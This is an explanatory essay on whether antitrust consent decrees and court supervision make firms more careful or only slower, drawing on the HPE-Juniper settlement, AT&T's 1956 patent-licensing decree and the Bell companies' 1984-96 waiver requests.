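# Do consent decrees and court supervision make firms more cautious or only slower?

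## Consent decrees, and the difference between caution and delay

A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so a judge can punish a breach as contempt of court. The company promises to stop certain conduct, sell part of its business or open its books to inspectors, and the government gives up its trial in return. In the United States the most famous decrees come from antitrust law, the law against monopolies and against mergers that damage competition. One broke up the AT&T telephone system in the 1980s, and another constrained Microsoft from 2002 to 2011. Privacy regulators, bank supervisors and criminal prosecutors use similar instruments. Some also require a monitor, an outsider who works inside the company, usually at its expense, to check and report on its compliance.

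Supporters of this kind of supervision expect it to make firms more careful, while critics expect it to make them slower. Either effect can occur without the other, and the usual evidence (managers' testimony, scandals, the size of the compliance department) doesn't separate them well. The distinction matters beyond antitrust because governments are now considering outside supervision for frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

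### The life of a decree

In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies ranked second and third in the American market for large organizations' wireless networks, and together with the leader, Cisco, they held more than 70 percent of it. The case went through nearly every stage in public and reached judgment in August 2026. Judge P. Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted what followed the suit in his *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

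Every antitrust decree needs a complaint, because a court cannot enter a judgment without a lawsuit. Often the two sides have already settled, and the government files the complaint and the settlement together. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Manual* (2014), the remedy should stop the illegal practice, prevent its return and restore the competition that would have existed without it. Staff lawyers negotiate the terms, and the division's assistant attorney general makes the final decision.

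In the HPE case, the staff wanted the merged company to sell Juniper's whole "campus and branch" business, which included its wireless products. HPE refused, bypassed the staff and appealed to the department's leadership, and reached a deal by the end of June 2025, less than two weeks before the trial date. It agreed to sell Instant On, a line mainly for smaller businesses, and to license the source code of the software that had made Juniper a dangerous rival. An expert for the states that opposed the deal estimated Instant On's share of the relevant market at 0.1 percent.

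Antitrust settlements by the Justice Department are reviewed under the Tunney Act. Congress passed it in 1974, after the Nixon administration let the conglomerate ITT keep an insurance company amid accusations that ITT had offered to help pay for the Republican convention. The U.S. Code's *Judgments* section requires the department to publish a proposed decree at least 60 days before it takes effect, along with a competitive impact statement explaining the case, the remedy and the alternatives the department considered. Anyone may comment. The judge must then decide whether the decree is in the public interest, considering its likely effect on competition, its enforcement terms, its duration and any ambiguity in its wording.

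In practice the review is light. *The Consent Decree Approval Process* (Collins, 2026), a set of lecture slides for a Georgetown law course, reports that most decrees draw no comments and that outright rejections are "extremely uncommon". Merging companies don't have to wait for the outcome. A judge usually signs an interim order within two or three days of the filing, and the department then lets the companies complete their deal.

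Pitts found two breaches of the Act's disclosure rules. HPE had left out some of its contacts with officials, including a lobbyist's meetings about the merger at the CIA and the Defense Department. The Justice Department had listed a full trial as the only alternative it considered, although it had also proposed a much larger sale. Pitts approved the decree anyway because the states had by then brought the missing facts to light. On the substance, the judge compared the decree with the risk that the government would lose at trial or drop the case, not with a blocked merger, which the court had no power to order by itself. Against that baseline, a remedy that helped "to at least a limited extent" was enough.

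Legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) wondered whether the Act still had any force. A scholar whose work Pitts had cited went further in The Sling's *The Fatally Flawed HPE-Juniper Decision*, arguing that the judge had misread the meaning of the public interest and the role of evidence of corruption. Whoever is right about the law, a judge's approval is weak evidence that a decree will reduce harm. The approval rests on a forecast and a lenient standard, and the Act does not require anyone to check the forecast later.

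Once the judge enters the decree, the company must meet deadlines and report regularly. HPE must send the department monthly affidavits about its compliance. If it fails to sell Instant On in time, a trustee takes over the sale and reports every month to the department and the court. Nearly all of the department's decrees also contain a "visitorial" clause, which lets government lawyers inspect records and interview employees. If the company breaks the terms, the department can ask the judge to enforce them, hold the company in contempt or order further relief. In HPE's case, the department can do so for four years after the decree ends, for violations that took place while it was in force.

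Either side can ask the judge to modify a decree when circumstances change. The Supreme Court held in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992) that the party seeking the change must show a significant shift in facts or law, and that the modification must fit that shift closely. AT&T's decree barred it from buying the regional telephone companies that it had given up, or their assets, and it wanted to buy McCaw, a mobile phone company that owned several local systems jointly with them. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (1994) turned AT&T down in April because it had made no serious attempt to meet the *Rufo* test. In August the same judge found the test met and allowed the purchase, with conditions, because the regional companies had bought so many mobile licences since the break-up that the ban now covered far more than anyone had foreseen, and an exception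 would at worst leave competition unchanged. AT&T received a waiver, which is a case-by-case permission to do something that an order otherwise forbids, so the ban itself stayed in place.

A decree expires at the end of its term unless a judge extends it, as one did with Microsoft's. HPE's will run for ten years, the U.S. Department of Justice's usual term since 1979, when it concluded that perpetual decrees were not in the public interest. Before then its lawyers had often set no end date, and in 2018 the department still counted nearly 1,300 of these old judgments on the books. When it began asking courts to end them, it argued that perpetual judgments rarely continue to protect competition, in part because they largely forbid what the law already forbids. In doing so, the department conceded that an order can keep taking up time and money long after it has stopped changing anyone's behaviour.

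### Other ways to bind a company

In a litigated judgment, a judge or jury decides at trial whether the company broke the law, and the judge then writes the remedy. Microsoft went through this before it settled, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* (2002). In June 2000, after a 78-day trial and 412 findings of fact, a judge ordered the company to split in two. An appeals court agreed the next year that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it accepted only 12 of the 20 acts the trial judge had relied on. The parties then agreed on a decree that restricted the company's conduct without breaking it up.

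A court must tie its remedy to the violations proved at trial, whereas a settlement can go further or fall short. Microsoft's *Memorandum in Support of the Second Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2002) says the company accepted duties "well beyond the remedies this Court properly could have ordered". HPE's decree, by contrast, demanded far less than the complaint had sought. Trials do not reliably produce harsher remedies either. Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports that a federal judge in Virginia considered a break-up too severe for Google's advertising technology business and ordered conduct rules instead. But settlements can be faster. The Justice Department settled with Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, mid-trial, while state attorneys general fought on and won a jury verdict. The department then defended its deal by arguing that it would free artists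 and venues much faster than any remedy the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles both competition and consumer protection, settles cases through consent orders that it issues itself after a 30-day comment period, without a judge's review. Collins explains that the government enforces these orders by suing for civil penalties or an injunction, and that a firm can be held in contempt only after a court has issued the injunction.

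Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges and then suspend them for an agreed period while the company meets set conditions, which may include a fine, a new compliance program or a monitor. They drop the charges if the company meets the conditions and can revive them if it does not. Judges have little say over the terms. The threat to the company therefore comes from the prosecutor, whereas under a consent decree it comes from the judge, so a result found for one may not hold for the other.

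### One hundred projects

Here, *caution* means a fall in the harmful conduct or risk that an order targets, relative to the amount of activity. *Delay* means spending more time or money to reach the same decisions, with no fall in risk. *Chill* means dropping harmless or useful activity because outsiders are watching the firm. *Symbolic compliance* means offices, forms and certificates that show obedience but do not change decisions.

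Suppose a firm proposes 100 projects a year, 10 of which would do harm, and nobody knows in advance which 10. Three supervisors might have the following effects.

| | Projects that go ahead | Harmful ones among them | Harmful share | Harmless projects lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| Regime A | 100, each eight weeks late | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| Regime B | 88, each eight weeks late | 3 | 3.4% | 5 |
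| Regime C | 70 | about 7 | 10% | about 27 |

Regime A only delays projects. Each one waits eight weeks for a review and then goes ahead unchanged. Regime B adds caution to the same delay. Its reviewers stop seven harmful projects and, by mistake, five harmless ones. Three of the remaining 88 do harm, so the risk per project falls by about two thirds, from 10% to 3.4%. In Regime C, the firm becomes nervous and drops 30 projects at random. On average, three of those would have been harmful and 27 harmless, so the risk per remaining project does not change.

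Regime C does reduce the number of harmful projects from ten to seven, and the objection that this matters whatever happens to the ratio of harm to activity is strong where a single harm would be catastrophic. But the firm could have got the same result without reviewers by choosing which projects to cancel by lottery, and it gave up nine harmless projects for each harmful one. Under Regime B, it gave up fewer than one harmless project for each harmful one. Defining caution relative to activity distinguishes a firm that has become careful from one that has only shrunk.

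Symbolic compliance can make Regime A look like Regime B on paper. The firm hires a review office that opens a file on each project, collects signatures and certifies at the end of the year that it has reviewed all 100. An inspector who checks the files would find both regimes fully compliant. The difference shows only in what happened to the projects, especially whether the reviewers ever changed or stopped one the firm wanted to pursue.

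### Why real cases rarely reveal the regime

Even a count of stopped projects can mislead. Managers who expect a competent review may abandon their worst ideas before filing a proposal, leaving reviewers little to reject. A lack of rejections may therefore mean that the review is ineffective or that it deters dangerous proposals.

Supervised firms are also not a random sample. The government tends to sue a company when its conduct is most conspicuous, so that conduct would probably improve somewhat even without a decree. The companies then help write their own terms. HPE told the Justice Department in May 2025 that it would accept no settlement that took away either its own main wireless business or Juniper's, and the decree took away neither. A comparison of strict and lenient decrees therefore partly compares firms by how much they were willing to concede. Pitts cited a 2013 review by John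 Kwoka, which found that merger remedies did not generally prevent price rises and that conduct rules did much worse than forced sales. The finding is useful, but the mergers that ended in conduct rules may have differed from the start.

The government sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, and no one can observe how IBM would have behaved in those years without the lawsuit. People can only guess, and many of the guesses come from interested parties. On 27 February 2002, both sides of the Microsoft settlement filed briefs in favour of it. The U.S. Department of Justice predicted that without a decree the company's anticompetitive practices "likely would continue unabated for several more years". Microsoft told the same judge that many of the activities behind the violations had ended years before. If the government was right, good behaviour after 2002 counts as caution, but if Microsoft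 was right, much of the decree forbade things the company had already given up.

Managers have reason to blame the law for a missed market, since that is less embarrassing than admitting bad judgment, and a firm that wants looser terms gains by emphasizing its burdens. Pitts noted that HPE had an interest in persuading officials that a larger sale was technically unworkable, but gave the claim some weight because the states did not seriously contest it. Supervisors have reason to emphasize the benefits of supervision, since their budgets and reputations depend on the belief that they prevent harm.

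Finally, avoided harms go unrecorded. Under Regime B, the public would learn about the three harmful projects that slipped through and hear complaints about the eight-week wait, but newspapers would not report the seven disasters that did not happen or the five good products that nobody launched. Small numbers also make the effect of supervision harder to judge. Under Regime C, where the firm drops projects blindly, chance alone will remove at least five of the ten harmful ones in about one year out of seven. An observer who looked at such a year would see harm cut by at least half and might well credit the supervisor.

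### Better evidence

The simplest improvement is a matched comparison. Researchers pair each supervised firm with an unsupervised one of similar size, business and past record, and follow both, as some have done with banks. This controls for differences that researchers can measure, but not for those they can't, such as whether the chief executive had already decided to reform the firm.

Natural experiments get around that problem when something unrelated to the firm's conduct decides who comes under supervision, or when. A law may apply only above a certain size, so that firms just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike except for the supervision. The ten-year expiry date can also be used, because the parties fix it in advance. If violations rise after a decree lapses on schedule, the decree was probably preventing them. If costs fall and nothing else changes, the decree was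 probably only causing delay. This method fails where judges extend the decrees of badly behaved firms, since the firms that leave on time are then the better-behaved ones. The mass termination of old judgments after 2018 is a poor test for a similar reason, as officials were deliberately looking for judgments that no longer mattered.

Randomized trials give the clearest answer. A regulator randomly chooses which firms get an inspector, or a firm randomly chooses which projects go to full review, so that on average the two groups differ only in supervision. But trials need many cases. To distinguish Regime B's 3.4 percent rate of harmful projects from the original 10 percent, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs about 225 completed projects in each group, which is more than four years of the firm's work. If only 1 percent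 of projects were harmful without supervision, and supervision cut the rate in the same proportion, each group would need about 2,400. Trials therefore suit frequent, countable wrongs spread over many firms, such as false pollution readings, much better than they suit a rare disaster at a single company.

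## The Bell System's forced patent sharing after 1956

More than twenty-five years before its break-up, AT&T signed another consent decree, which left the company intact and made it give away its patents. In January 1949 the Justice Department had accused it of monopolizing telephone equipment. AT&T's operating companies provided most of the country's telephone service and bought their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, which used technology from Bell Labs, the research arm. Together these companies formed the Bell System. Western Electric made more than 90 percent of American telephone equipment, and the government wanted to separate it from AT&T and split it into three competing firms.

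Instead, the case ended in a settlement on 24 January 1956. Economists have since measured its effects against a control group, which is possible for few decrees. They found that almost all the gains went to firms outside the business that the lawsuit was about.

### Terms that AT&T could accept

Under the decree, AT&T had to license its patents to anyone who asked. Licences were free for patents issued before the signing date. For later patents, AT&T could charge "reasonable" royalties, and a judge would set the rate if the parties disagreed. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse did not get the free licences because they already had agreements to swap patents with Bell. Judge Biunno summarized the remaining terms in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981). AT&T had to give licensees manufacturing drawings and specifications for a reasonable fee, and the Justice Department had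 its usual rights of inspection. The decree also confined AT&T to "common carrier" communications, meaning services open to the public at charges that regulators control. Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that the Bell companies used. The few exceptions included government work, telephone directory advertising and the artificial larynx.

AT&T had largely chosen these terms. After the Eisenhower administration took office in 1953, the attorney general invited the company to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury". In June 1954 AT&T sent a list whose only major concession was to license its patents at reasonable royalties. The secretary of defense argued for keeping Western Electric in the Bell System, since the military relied on Bell Labs. AT&T's shares had risen by about 11 percent relative to other large companies in early 1954, as talks began, and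 did not rise further when the decree was signed in 1956. Investors apparently expected a cheap settlement. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" because it left Western Electric as the Bell System's exclusive supplier.

Sources differ on how many patents became free. *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* (Langlois, 2024) gives about 8,600, a figure from a 1956 press report. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counts 7,820, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents, from a list of patent numbers in the record of a 1958 congressional hearing. It treats the patents of Teletypesetter, a Bell company, as unaffected because the decree exempted them, which may explain part of the gap. The lower count is more reliable because anyone can check it patent by patent.

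### Seventeen percent more citations

To find out whether free access led to more invention, the economists counted patent citations. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent must cite it, even if the patent is free to use, so citations give a rough count of the later inventions that drew on it. The count is noisy because patent examiners add some citations.

The economists then estimated how often other companies would have cited Bell's patents without the decree. They matched each Bell patent with patents from other owners that were published in the same year, belonged to the same technology class and had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. They used only Bell patents published before 1949, so that Bell could not have changed what it patented in response to the case. This gave them 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 controls.

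From 1949 to 1954 other companies cited the Bell patents and the comparison patents at almost the same rate. In 1955 they began citing the Bell patents more often, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. The rise began a year before the decree, but a settlement was already in sight, and the New York Times reported on the talks in May 1955. Bell evidently knew the outline too, because in the first half of 1955 its patents began to move through the patent office more slowly than comparable ones, and a patent issued after the cut-off date could still earn royalties.

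Between 1955 and 1960, a Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, compared with the roughly 0.115 it would have received without the decree. This 17 percent increase adds up to about 940 extra citations over six years and 7,820 patents. The economists valued the additional inventions at up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars, an upper limit that assumes none of them would have existed without the decree.

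The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The study's margin of error spans increases of roughly 7 to 28 percent, and an earlier version, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, estimated 7 percent. The journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues' *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), reports a lasting increase, again only in markets outside telecommunications. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) gives that version's upper limit as $5.8 billion.

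The decree gave nothing new to General Electric, RCA or Westinghouse, or to ITT, which already shared patents with Bell. If Bell's patents had simply become more useful in the mid-1950s, these four companies should also have cited them more often. They did not, although they accounted for 12 percent of all citations to Bell patents.

Companies may also cite a patent more readily once its owner can no longer sue them over it, which would raise citations without any extra invention. Watzinger and colleagues therefore counted all new patents from other companies, comparing narrow technical fields where Bell had held a freed patent with similar fields where it had not. Patenting rose by about 25 percent in the first group. But this is weaker evidence that the decree increased invention, because the rise began in 1953, before the decree, and Bell may have held patents in fields that were about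 to grow anyway.

### Small firms gained, but not in telephones

Inventors and companies that were both new and small made about a third of all citations to Bell patents but accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. New meant having filed a first patent within the previous ten years, and small meant having held fewer than ten patents before 1949. This group's citations to Bell patents rose by 32 percent, compared with 6 percent for everyone else.

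The likely reason is how Bell licensed its patents before the decree. It charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sale price, with lower rates for companies that licensed their own patents in return. A large manufacturer could make that trade, but a start-up with two patents had little to offer. Former Bell employees and their co-inventors also had an advantage before the decree, and the extra citations after it came from people with no link to the company.

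The lawsuit was about telephone equipment, but the decree achieved almost nothing in that industry. About 42 percent of the freed patents were most likely to be used there, yet nearly all the extra citations came from inventions in other fields, such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. Rivals could now build telephones with Bell's technology but had almost nobody to sell them to, because the operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that it had not made. A witness told Congress that a licence was useless with "no market in which you can sell the product". Stanley Barnes, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, had anticipated this in 1954, when he described licensing at reasonable rates as "only good window dressing".

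Exclusion from the market explains the lack of new innovation by other firms in telephone technology better than a shortage of ideas does, because Bell's own patenting in the field did not slow after 1956. The decree did not make Bell more cautious, since Bell went on shutting out its rivals. The decree's benefits were a side effect of Bell Labs having worked on so many things that AT&T did not sell.

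### Did the decree only write down what Bell already did?

Langlois, an economic historian, argues that the agreement formalized what was already policy. Bell Labs had little interest in royalties, because the operating companies paid for its research through a fee that they passed on to telephone customers. AT&T also bought a great deal of electrical technology, so it stood to gain if its suppliers improved on its inventions. His main evidence is the transistor, the electronic switch that Bell Labs invented in 1947 and that made modern computers possible. An AT&T vice president later recalled that "it was to our interest to spread it around".

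Bell shared its transistor technology about four years before the decree. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, describe a nine-day symposium in April 1952 at which Bell taught more than 100 people from nearly 40 companies how transistors worked and how to make them. More than 30 of the companies then bought a licence, paying $25,000 as an advance on royalties. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, took Bell's course, and the young company that became Sony bought a licence in 1953 to make pocket radios.

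The data support Langlois on this point. Citations to the transistor patents started to climb in 1953. Watzinger and colleagues estimate the rise at 52 percent but warn against taking the size literally because the invention was so exceptional. Citations did not jump again when the decree cut the royalty to zero in 1956, and Nagler and colleagues also found that lower royalties made no difference. Companies at the symposium increased their transistor work the most relative to their earlier patenting, which suggests that the teaching mattered as well as the licence.

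The transistor is a poor guide to Bell's other patents, however. Even under a broad definition, transistor patents make up only 168 of the 4,533 Bell patents in the main comparison, and leaving them out does not change the 17 percent estimate. Bell held no symposium for most of its patents. Yet citations to them rose after 1954 while citations to General Electric's and RCA's patents stayed flat, which suggests that the decree did more than confirm the access outsiders already had. Companies that already held a Bell licence also responded less than those that did not. The decree changed the terms of access, mostly for firms that had been too small to bargain.

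Even the 1952 licences may owe something to antitrust law. Bell offered them three years into a lawsuit that threatened to split it up, and historians cited by Nagler and colleagues think its managers did not want to draw attention to its power by charging high prices. Its engineers also wanted to learn from what outsiders did with the transistor, and nobody can now tell how much each motive mattered. Nor can the study show how Bell would have behaved without the lawsuit, because it compares Bell under threat with Bell bound by a decree. If the lawsuit had already loosened Bell's licensing by 1954, that change is part of the study's baseline, so the 17 percent may understate the total effect of the case.

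### Bell Labs carried on

Bell cited its own earlier patents slightly less after 1955, by about 0.006 citations per patent a year, but this offset less than a third of the rise in citations by other companies. Bell Labs grew from 6,000 employees in 1950 to 10,000 in 1955 and 15,000 in 1965, although critics of forced licensing expect a company to invent less when it has to share the results.

Watzinger and colleagues also built a "synthetic Bell", an estimate of how many patents the company would have filed if it had kept its 1946–48 share of each technical field. Bell actually filed slightly fewer. Comparisons with individual companies vary more. Bell's patenting grew about as fast as that of similar firms, though at the low end of their range, and much more slowly than General Electric's. With only one Bell System to study, the result depends on the choice of comparison.

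Telephone regulation probably reduced the decree's effect on AT&T. Regulators let the company earn a fixed rate of return on its investment, so it could recover the cost of research through telephone charges. It could also still collect royalties on new patents, at rates close to the old ones. Few companies today have that protection, so Bell's steady research spending does not show that an ordinary competitive firm would respond the same way.

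Bell's research did change direction after 1956, when a larger share of its patents concerned telephone equipment, the only business in which it could use its inventions itself. The change came from the ban on other businesses, which proved much harder to apply than the patent clauses.

### Unix and the smoke alarm

In 1969 Bell Labs researchers began writing Unix, an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer and its programs. After two of them, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, publicly described it in 1973, universities asked for copies. AT&T could not enter the software business, but it had a tradition of licensing its technology. According to the usual histories of Unix, AT&T's lawyers chose a cautious middle course, in which the company would license the code to universities cheaply and as is, without advertising it, supporting users or promising to fix faults. These histories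 rest largely on the memories of people involved, so the policy is better documented than the legal reasoning behind it.

Users had to fix the faults themselves. They exchanged repairs and improvements, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed its own influential version of Unix. As with the patents, outsiders could build on an invention that AT&T could not exploit. But this time the decree also had a chilling effect, because AT&T gave up a harmless business for fear of breaking it and left users without a supplier.

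The wording gave the lawyers reason to be careful, because the ban allowed businesses "incidental" to communications, and by the 1970s computers and telephone networks were merging. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, ordered AT&T to offer telephones and data services through a separate subsidiary, without the usual published rates. The Justice Department argued that obeying the order would break the 1956 decree, so AT&T asked the court in New Jersey to interpret the decree.

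In September 1981, after the ban had been in force for 25 years, Biunno ruled that the decree was not an obstacle. He used a smoke alarm to show how hard it was to draw the line. AT&T could probably offer one that called the fire station over the telephone network, but perhaps not one that only made a noise. He didn't have to decide what "incidental" meant.

### Who enforced the free licences

The patent clauses needed much less supervision. In 25 years, neither the government nor AT&T had used the court's continuing power over the decree against the other. Other parties had, most recently a company that asked the judge to set the terms of a licence for patents on modems, the devices that let computers communicate over telephone lines. The companies that wanted the patents thus checked AT&T's compliance themselves, since they knew at once if it refused and had a commercial reason to complain.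 The free patents left little to argue about because each had a number and the price was zero. Only the later patents, which carried "reasonable" royalties, required a judge's opinion.

A one-time transfer that others can check needs little supervision, but firms can still evade it. Bell applied for patents more slowly in 1955, which moved some inventions past the cut-off date, and no inspection after 1956 could have reversed that. The larger limit is that such a transfer mainly changes what other firms can do. Bell's patents helped makers of instruments and radios, which had their own customers, but did little for telephone makers, whose main potential customer was Bell. In 1974 the government sued AT&T again over much the same conduct, and that case ended in the company's break-up.

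## The Bell companies' need for court permission, 1984 to 1996

The government's 1974 case against AT&T went to trial in 1981 and was settled after eleven months of evidence. Judge Harold Greene of the federal district court in Washington entered the settlement as a decree on 24 August 1982. This time AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. It kept its long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and it regained the right to enter other businesses, which the 1956 decree had taken away. On 1 January 1984 the 22 local companies left AT&T and came under seven independent regional companies, the Bell companies.

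The break-up rested on the theory that a company with a local telephone monopoly would use it against its long-distance rivals. Nearly every long-distance call began and ended on a local line, and in most places one company owned all the local lines. While AT&T owned them, it could give its long-distance rivals worse connections or use profits from local service to undercut them. Separate ownership removed the motive to do so, because a local company that sold no long-distance service gained nothing by obstructing the companies that did. But the Bell companies still had their local monopolies, and they would have the same motive as AT&T if they entered long distance themselves.

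The *Modification of Final Judgment*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered in 1982, barred the Bell companies from providing long-distance service, making telephone equipment and offering "information services", which meant storing or processing information for customers over telephone lines. The court divided the country into 164 areas, and any call between two of them counted as long distance. The judgment also barred the companies from any other business that was not a regulated natural monopoly, so a Bell company needed the court's permission even to lease photocopiers.

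A Bell company could be released from a ban by showing that there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its local monopoly to impede competition in the new market. Until then, its managers had to sign certificates acknowledging that they could be fired or imprisoned for contempt for a breach. The decree combined a one-time change of ownership with a continuing duty to ask permission before entering restricted markets.

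### From request to ruling

By mid-1984 the Bell companies had asked to enter so many markets that Greene set a procedure for their requests. A company first took its request to the Justice Department, which examined it and negotiated conditions. Four conditions applied to almost every request. The company had to run the new business through a separate subsidiary, and the subsidiary had to raise its own money without giving lenders a claim on the parent. The company also had to let the department inspect the business, and its investment in such ventures could not exceed a tenth of its estimated net revenues.

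The department then reported to the court, and rivals and other interested parties could comment. If the department favoured the request, its proposed order took effect unless someone objected within 14 days or Greene had doubts. He ruled on contested requests, and the losing side could appeal.

In December 1984 Greene granted all 13 requests then before the court. The companies had withdrawn two others after the department recommended against them. Eight of the 13 had been ready for a decision since 10 October and the last had been ready for only four days, so the system moved quickly at first.

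The review also changed what the companies did, rather than only delaying their projects. Bell Atlantic, which was buying an equipment-leasing business, agreed that the business would neither finance Bell Atlantic's own telephone companies nor lease out equipment that carried long-distance calls. Greene wrote that without such conditions the court could not have let the companies into these markets. It is less clear whether the conditions prevented harm. Greene assumed that the companies would keep their promises, and in the one case he called close, on computer sales and repair, he could only urge the department to be "particularly vigilant".

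### One request, 1987 to 1996

In 1987 the Bell companies asked Greene to let them carry their mobile customers' long-distance calls. He refused. They later tried again with a joint motion, and the Justice Department had responded by July 1994.

A mobile call went by radio to a nearby tower and then to the mobile company's central switch. A long-distance call then had to travel from that switch to the network of the customer's long-distance carrier, usually over a line owned by the local Bell company. A Bell company that also sold long distance could give its rivals bad connections on that line.

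The Bell companies argued that they no longer controlled the local link for long-distance mobile calls, because independent firms had begun to offer the same link. Spulber (1995), in *Deregulating Telecommunications*, likewise argued that the reasons for the bans no longer held because technology and markets had changed. But the change had barely begun in the mobile market, where the Bell companies conceded that at least 90 percent of long-distance calls still went through the local telephone company. MCI, AT&T's main long-distance rival, said it could not afford to use the independents for any of its calls.

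Greene put the motion aside while Congress considered a telecommunications bill, took it up when the bill failed, and on 28 April 1995 granted it in part. The Justice Department had proposed five conditions, of which Greene adopted four:

- The mobile business had to be a separate subsidiary.
- The department had to approve a plan for treating rival carriers equally.
- The Bell company could only resell other carriers' long-distance service, with no more than 45 percent from any one of them.
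- It had to price and market long distance separately from its mobile service, so that customers could compare offers.

He rejected the fifth, an order not to discriminate, because the companies already had that duty and another order would not make them obey it. He then added his own condition that the companies could offer the service only in areas where an independent firm already provided the link and no law hindered it. The department had 90 days to check each application.

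The Bell companies appealed against the conditions, and the U.S. Department of Justice appealed against Greene's addition. Its *Reply Brief for the United States as Cross-Appellant*, filed in October 1995, argued that so few independent links existed that the added condition "largely bars" the service. The condition also gave rivals little protection, since an independent firm satisfied it even when charging more than anyone would pay. AT&T and MCI, which would have faced the new competition, defended the condition. The appeals court scheduled the argument for 19 January 1996. On 8 February President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which let the Bell companies offer long distance to their mobile customers immediately.

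More than eight years had passed since the first refusal, and some of that delay was useful. In 1987 the companies had wanted the ban lifted without conditions, and nobody had yet proposed the safeguards that the department drew up in 1994. By then independent links had also appeared in a few cities. But the months spent waiting for Congress added no protection, and the last dispute concerned a restriction that the government's own antitrust lawyers thought unnecessary.

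### Objections from competitors

Most of the comments in 1984 came from firms already in the markets that the Bell companies wanted to enter. Greene refused to discount them for that reason, since these firms knew best how a monopolist could hurt them, but he warned that he would not let them use the procedure to block legitimate competition. Some came close to doing so. A telephone company serving the Gulf of Mexico objected to a mobile network for oil rigs and pleasure boats mainly because it would bring competition to the area. Homequity, which managed employee relocations, wanted a special bidding process under court supervision before a Bell company could offer real estate services. TRW filed comments ten days late opposing the Bell companies' plans to sell and repair computers. Two Bell companies told Greene that TRW resented losing its own bid for a repair firm that Bell Atlantic was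 buying. He considered TRW's arguments anyway, and they made the case a close one.

Under the 1956 decree, companies that wanted Bell's patents policed AT&T by complaining. This did little harm, because a complaint could only win them access that AT&T already owed. After 1984, competitors had the same incentive to complain, but a successful complaint could now keep another firm out of a market.

AT&T had the strongest position of all, as a dispute over network signals illustrates. Besides voices, a call carries signals for the network, such as the number dialled and whether the line is busy. In the 1980s telephone companies began to send these signals over a separate network, which connected calls faster and made caller identification possible. The Bell companies estimated in 1989 that 27 pairs of signalling switches could cover all 164 areas, but the decree required them to connect with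 long-distance carriers inside every area. In February 1989 US West, one of the seven Bell companies, asked for a waiver that would let carriers collect the signals at a few central points, and the other six joined the request.

The Justice Department supported the request, but AT&T and MCI opposed it. Those two carriers had already paid to build signalling links to almost every area, and the waiver would have spared their smaller rivals that expense.

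Because AT&T had signed the decree, its objection changed the legal test. If no party objected, a court would approve a change unless it was certain to lessen competition, but once AT&T objected, the Bell companies had to prove there was no substantial possibility that they would impede competition. Greene found that they had not proved this and refused the waiver in 1990. The appeals court upheld the refusal in July 1992, almost three and a half years after the request.

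The Justice Department warned the appeals court against giving AT&T a "strong incentive to oppose pro-competitive decree modifications". In *United States v. Western Electric Co.* (1992), Judge Silberman replied for the majority that AT&T could block only changes that might well harm competition. He also saw a real danger in this change, because the Bell companies would have taken over a part of long-distance service in which carriers were competing. The Bell companies had also damaged their case by insisting on a nationwide waiver when AT&T would have accepted temporary ones for areas with few calls. While the case went on, they installed many more of the switches, which made it harder to argue that the cost was prohibitive.

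The effect of AT&T's position is clearer in two bans that the appeals court had reviewed together in 1990. AT&T did not oppose lifting the ban on information services, so the court applied the easier test and told Greene to reconsider. AT&T, which made telephone equipment, opposed lifting the manufacturing ban, so the harder test applied and the ban stayed. The government took the same side on both bans, so the outcomes differed because a competitor objected to one of the changes. According to Silberman, the court would have sent the manufacturing ban back to Greene too if AT&T had not objected.

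Companies that had not signed the decree could still cause delay. After Greene lifted the information-services ban, 21 organizations appealed. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Western Electric Company* (1993) lists newspaper, broadcasting and cable associations among them, along with the online services CompuServe and Prodigy. The appellants lost in May 1993. The Bell companies used the same tactic when AT&T bought the mobile company McCaw under a separate decree. Four of them filed objections, and one asked the court to restrict how AT&T advertised McCaw's calling areas, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1995).

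### Did the waiting buy anything?

Rubin and Dezhbakhsh (1995) report in *Costs of delay and rent-seeking under the modification of final judgment* that the court eventually granted most of the Bell companies' requests. Even assuming that every decision was correct, they conclude that the delays cost far more than any reasonable estimate of the benefits. They would add the costs of uncertainty and of "rent-seeking", the money firms spend on lawyers and lobbying to win or block favours from the state.

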